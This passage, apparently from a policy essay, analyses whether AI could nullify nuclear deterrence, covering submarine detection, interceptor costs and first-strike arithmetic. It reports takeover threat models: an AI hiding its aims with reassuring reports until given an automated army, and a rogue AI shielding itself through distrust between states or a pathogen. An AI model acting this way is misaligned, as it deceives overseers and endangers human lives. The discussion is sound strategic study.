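The only threat the home state can easily carry out against the AI is cutting its power, which needs no nuclear weapons. Even this might achieve little if the home state acted alone. Suppose its data centres held 70% of the computing power available to the AI, and data centres in the rival country held the rest. If the computing power in the rival country kept tripling every year, the AI would regain its original computing power in a little over a year. Meanwhile, the rival would have working AI and the home state would not, so the home state's leaders would face strong pressure to turn the power back on.

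The rival's cooperation is therefore more useful than any weapon, but it may be hard to get. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening sabotage, and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that they have a strong incentive to make such threats. A rival that believes this will be suspicious if it is told to switch off its data centres because a dangerous AI is in them, since a saboteur would send the same message. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence, partly because the rules are much less clear.

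The rival has a reason to listen, since the AI threatens it too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes takeover by a misaligned superintelligence among the reasons a state might act against another's project. But the AI could also make the rival an offer, such as the technology to overtake the home state. The rival would then have to choose whether to shut down valuable computers, as the home state wants, or keep them running for the AI.

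Nuclear strikes on the rival's data centres would be an attack on the rival, whatever the home state said about its purpose. Threatening such strikes would do little to deter an AI that had backups elsewhere, and the rival would threaten to retaliate. Under Goldstein and Salib's rule that nuclear threats are believable only when survival is at stake, both states' threats could be believable, because the home state's survival may be at stake and the rival's would be once missiles were launched.

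High-altitude explosions would spread the damage further without solving this problem, and other governments could mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 explosions. They would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long each gap would need to be. He also warns that the AI might restore itself from backups or keep using shielded robots, while people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

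A rough calculation shows how sure the leaders would have to be before striking. Let h be the chance that the AI will defeat humanity if nobody strikes. Let R be the chance that the rival answers the strike with a full nuclear attack, and L the chance that the strike stops the AI. If nuclear war and defeat by AI count as equally bad, striking lowers the total risk only if

h > R / (R + L − RL)

| Chance the rival retaliates (R) | Chance the strike stops the AI (L) | How sure the leaders must be (h) |
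|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 10% | 30% | 27% |

Persuading the rival beforehand changes the answer enormously, while making the strike three times as likely to work barely changes it when the rival will probably retaliate. The formula also favours striking too much, because it leaves out the people the strike would kill and the possibility of fighting the AI by other means. A home state that had won the rival's trust would probably not need to strike, since the two governments could turn off the power together.

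The AI's best protection in this example is therefore the distrust between the two governments, and it needs no weapon of its own. A pathogen would make its position much stronger, because neither the home state nor its rival could then cut the power without risking the lives of its own citizens. An AI with copies in both countries that depended on people in both would also be taking a risk, because either government might decide that it was bluffing.

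## Whether the claim that AI could nullify deterrence is given up

The hostile AI in the two-country example never disabled a missile. Both arsenals still worked, but distrust between the governments protected it. If an AI can get past nuclear weapons in this way, the restated argument may no longer depend on the disarming claim, which is that AI would let one state destroy, block or intercept another's second strike. But an argument can stop relying on a claim without rejecting it. The disarming claim is also easy to confuse with the takeover claim, which is that a rogue AI could prevail over a humanity that has nuclear weapons.

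### Neither claim implies the other

If nobody ever learns to track missile submarines, stop a large salvo or cut leaders off from their forces, the claim that AI could nullify deterrence is false. Shulman's AIs could still conceal their aims with reassuring reports until people had built them an automated army, and that army could still refuse its orders. The plan might fail for other reasons, but no step in it requires disabling a missile. The takeover claim could therefore be true even if every arsenal were safe from attack.

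If software could track every submarine and mobile launcher at all times, a nuclear-armed government could immediately fire warheads at them, but a rogue AI on rented servers with the same information would have no warheads to fire. If the AIs all obeyed their governments, one state could disarm another without any AI prevailing over humanity.

An extra premise, that a rogue AI commands the leading state's forces, connects the two claims. If those forces can disarm every other nuclear power, then so can the AI. That would solve a hard problem for an AI that had taken over one country but still faced the nuclear arsenals of the others.

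Shulman's story of AI takeover is harder to apply to one state disarming another. The AI's great advantage in that story is that it already runs the machines people rely on. A government would have this advantage over a rival only if the rival ran its forces on AI that the government had corrupted. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale examines how AI might help a state destroy another's nuclear weapons. He expects Russia to see the danger of using another country's AI in its military, and to use only openly available models several years behind the best. Such a model could still contain hidden weaknesses, but Russia could keep it away from its nuclear forces.

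### What happens to the claim in the restated argument

Goldstein and Salib complained in 2025 that discussions of military AI generally leave out nuclear deterrence, and Karnofsky's essay leaves it out too. None of the writers discussed here directly addresses whether the restated argument gives up the claim that AI could nullify deterrence, so the answer has to be inferred from the claims each of them keeps and drops.

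The case that they have abandoned it would run like this:

1. The early case for the disarming claim relied on new technology, such as Gubrud's tiny sensors, sabotage machines and self-copying interceptor factories.
2. The restated argument does without such technology.
3. It puts nothing in its place.
4. Anyone who exchanges the older argument for the restated one therefore loses the grounds for the disarming claim.

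This shows at most that the claim has lost its support, not that it is false. A mathematician who proves a theorem without a disputed axiom has not denied the axiom, and Shulman likewise set nanotechnology aside without denying that it might work. Still, someone who accepts only the restated argument has no reason yet to believe the disarming claim, and shouldn't carry it over from the older argument out of habit.

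Another possibility is that the claim is unnecessary. This fits Karnofsky's argument best, though whether it can ignore an enemy's missiles depends on how the takeover happens. An AI that works in secret gives nuclear states no target, so it doesn't need to disarm them. But after a mutiny by automated forces, people might still command submarines and silos, and other countries would still have theirs. An AI in that position would be much safer if it could disarm them.

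Shulman rejects premise 3. He told Patel that AI reading sensor data might locate missiles carried by truck as well as submarines. He mentioned India and Pakistan, which move their nuclear weapons around because of the threat of a disarming strike. Kokotajlo's list of useful military software included better aim for anti-missile defences. Both remarks are brief and tentative, but they show that neither man thought disarming a rival required nanotechnology.

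The restated argument drops the old support for the claim that AI could nullify deterrence, but keeps the claim. It now relies on the assumption that better software and more machines of existing kinds could find, destroy or intercept nuclear weapons. Hundreds of millions of capable AI copies would make that more plausible, but their number alone doesn't show that it would work.

### Why a government cannot simply borrow the argument

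If many AI copies could overpower humanity with money, allies and existing tools, a government with the same resources might seem able to overpower a nuclear rival. It could certainly become very good at conventional war. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

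But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If it had owned even a few nuclear missiles that could survive an attack, the coalition would have had to weigh the war's aims against the loss of cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance," which lets a state subdue its opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly," which overturns the nuclear balance as well. Numbers and money lead naturally to subnuclear dominance, but a strategic monopoly also requires overcoming the opponents' nuclear arsenals.

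A rogue AI might not have to nullify deterrence if it could accept the loss of most of its copies and rebuild from the rest. A government cannot restore a destroyed city from a backup, so it needs to be nearly certain of success, which is hard with so many targets. If a rival had five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on the roads, and the attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one, that chance would have to be about 99.9% to give the attacker a 90% chance of destroying them all.

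| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 5 submarines | Chance of destroying all 5 submarines and all 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The middle column resembles the situation Pimpale thinks most favourable to an attacker. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise strike would have to find only a handful of submarines. Even then, an attacker with a 99% chance of success against each submarine has about a one in 20 chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine may carry 200 warheads. The misses might also be correlated, since a trick that fooled the software about one submarine could fool it about several.

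Strategists disagree about how much a partial success would matter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy, by his account, has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Pimpale thinks that what counts as success for an attacker depends heavily on whether it would tolerate losing a city or two. He suggests that authoritarian governments, and governments already at war, might accept more damage.

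The disarming claim therefore has no fixed technical threshold, because AI that could not disarm a rival safely enough for one government might do so for another that cared less about its people. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the concern that automation will push governments to care less, since leaders who are personally safe lose a practical reason to protect civilians once machines run the industry. The paper expects this to raise the risk of reckless bargaining more than the risk of deliberate nuclear war. A government that thought this way would be much more like the rogue AI with its expendable copies, so the restated argument would apply to it better. But it would first need an economy that could run without most of its people.

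### Finding the submarines and launchers

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy a rival's deterrent. Better sensors and analysis would locate even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would get behind enemy lines and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He writes that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage, and treats new inventions, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons remotely, as a bonus.

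His case still relies heavily on new technology. He expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His drones would need advances in stealth, and they do much the same job as the insect-sized saboteurs that Gubrud imagined in 1997. Only the better analysis of sensor data clearly belongs among the existing means that Shulman had in mind.

Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could be right but are not convinced, because physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater, however good the detector. They also warn that people discussing AI often make the mistake of underrating how much it could change, or of imagining a godlike system for which nothing is too difficult.

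Winter-Levy describes a more gradual way AI might find submarines. It would combine sonar recordings with data from magnetic detectors, which pick up the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and from radar satellites, which may show a faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones could also patrol, but he says most cannot stay at sea for long or communicate secretly over long distances. A network covering the whole ocean would need sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

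Mobile launchers look like easier targets. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can analyze. Some launchers have appeared in parades through Beijing, so anyone can find pictures of them and estimates of their speed and weight. An AI trained on this material could greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to search and bombard.

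The defender can reply with simple measures such as hanging nets over roads, driving the trucks faster and building dummy launchers. If each of 100 launchers travels with nine dummies that an attacker cannot distinguish from it, the attacker has 1,000 targets to hit. China has only about 600 warheads, so it could not hit them all even if it used its entire arsenal and each warhead destroyed a target. In a crisis the defender might also destroy the satellites watching the roads, and none of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

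AI could also help hide nuclear forces. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine, and software that inserts fake images into an enemy's satellite feed. It concludes that any decisive lead in hiding or finding these forces may be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

Winter-Levy would worry more about a sudden advance in software than about a network of new sensors. Other states could see sensors being deployed across an ocean and would have time to respond, but they might never learn that a rival had become much better at analyzing data it already held. Disarming a rival through better software, which is the version closest to Shulman's claim, is therefore also the most likely to take the rival by surprise.

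The attacker, however, could not rehearse the strike. Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to trust it, knowing that a hidden decoy or a software flaw could lead to millions of deaths. An attack on the computers that carry launch orders would also be hard to rehearse, because a test on the real network might look like the start of a war. Even if that attack succeeded completely, it might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed, and the letter may contain an order to fire.

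### Making a first strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, relies less on invention. He argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make known technologies cheap enough by the mid-2030s. His AIs need not be superintelligent. They do most of the engineering and office work in weapons projects, and the forecast doesn't assume any progress in robotics. A state would use the savings to build several things:

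- Radar satellites would look for submarine wakes. Others would use pulses of light that can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the boats, since the satellites would see them only now and then.
- Missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast would arrive in under ten minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply.
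- More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that this might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders more willing to attack.
- About 100,000 interceptors in orbit, with thousands more on the ground, would stop whatever survived.

His evidence for the savings comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%, mostly for mental work that AI might do. But if AI eliminated all of these costs, the companies would still spend roughly a third to a half of what they spend now. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale hopes for would also require eliminating most of the manufacturing cost. He replies that manufacturing also includes a good deal of engineering work, and that many components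 are expensive because companies make so few. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand.

Missile defence depends heavily on the price of interceptors. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55%. Firing four at each missile would stop it about 96% of the time, but would use up the whole stock after 11 missiles. He asks readers to imagine that an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, which makes defence more expensive than attack, and that an AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. The 100,000 orbiting interceptors he discusses would then cost $10 billion instead of $1 trillion.

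The comparison assumes one interceptor for each missile, which is far too few in orbit. Orbiting interceptors circle the Earth, so only a small share are ever close enough to a launch site to reach a missile while its engines are burning. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. By the same estimate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. Stopping a modern missile that burns out faster would take many times more interceptors. If it took five times as many, 100,000 interceptors could stop only about 12 missiles, which a single submarine can carry.

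Pimpale's defence has to stop only the few weapons that survive the first strike, so this does not refute him, but it does mean that the first strike must be nearly perfect. Even one missed submarine could be too many. A defender could also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, which it says can travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory before a war.

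| Proposed route to disarming a rival | Who suggests it | Does it need a new kind of machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software for reading existing sensor data | Shulman | No |
| Very many satellites, underwater drones and interceptors | Pimpale | Mostly no, but they must be far cheaper than today's |
| Mouse-sized sabotage drones | Aschenbrenner | Yes |
| Switching off nuclear weapons remotely | Aschenbrenner, as a bonus | Yes, and nobody knows how it would work |

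Neither of the top two routes depends on a machine that scientists doubt anyone can build. Shulman's is cheap and secret, but the data may contain no trace of a quiet submarine. Pimpale's would collect better data but requires years of building that a rival could watch. He estimates two to five years from the time a state gains a large enough lead in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its missile shield, Golden Dome, was three years, long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project. Pimpale and the paper disagree mainly about which side would make better use of those years. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can invent the next.

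### Outgrowing a rival instead

A state that cannot disarm its rival might still weaken it over time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China is probably safe from American disarmament, because it has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons give it to protect them better. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. If the United States and China filled their territory with factories that build more factories, Russia's economy would shrink in comparison until only its nuclear weapons gave it any influence. Its government might eventually collapse, as the Soviet one did. The smaller nuclear powers are weaker still, since they have fewer warheads and mostly depend on larger states.

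Winter-Levy gives a reason to doubt that wealth would be enough. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they can rarely force it to do anything it strongly opposes. Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year. If the American economy, now about 15 times the size of Russia's, grew by 30% a year while Russia's grew by 2%, it would take about 17 years to become 1,000 times as large. If the American economy doubled every year, it would take a little over six. Even then, the United States would only have the economic advantage over Russia that it already has over North Korea.

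North Korea is an imperfect comparison, because China supplies it with coal and food. Russia might be more fragile without such a patron, though China could choose to take on that role. The Soviet collapse doesn't show that an economic lead reliably brings down a nuclear state, because it is one case with many causes. Outgrowing a rival may require no new weapon, but it does require self-expanding industry, which nobody has yet built. The rival would also keep its missiles throughout, including during the dangerous period when its leaders could see that they were losing.

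### What follows for strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives two reasons why states might threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. A state could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it could keep control of a highly capable AI and pose "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". The first reason depends on the claim that AI could take over. The second depends on a different claim, such as that AI could disarm a state's rivals or that the leading state would outgrow the others until they collapsed.

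Goldstein and Salib argue that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. That would be a serious loss, but it may not justify bombing a rival's data centre, which could start a nuclear war. Rivals would still share the danger of a rogue AI. A government that doubts the disarming claim but accepts the takeover claim should therefore worry less about a rival's well-controlled AI and more about anyone's badly controlled AI, including its own.

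Doubt that AI could nullify deterrence also weakens part of Aschenbrenner's case for winning the AI race, because a smaller military advantage justifies taking fewer risks with safety. His other reason for wanting a long lead still holds. A leader with time to spare could slow down to make its systems safe, whether or not those systems could disarm a rival.

States may act on the claim that AI makes a disarming strike possible, even if the claim is false. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrents to build more warheads, leave less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. Winter-Levy adds that trucks driven faster to avoid detection will have more accidents. He and Lalwani recommend that officials be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, check nuclear command systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and bring AI experts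 into discussions of nuclear policy. According to the Modern War Institute article, however, uncertainty about where the weapons are might also discourage a first strike.

A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing used for weapons research, but Pimpale doubts that the leading state would have any reason to sign one. The possibility of an AI takeover might give it a reason. The satellites, drones and interceptors that let a government disarm its rivals would presumably run on AI. If that AI stopped obeying, it would have the means to disarm every other nuclear power, which a rogue AI on rented servers would lack.
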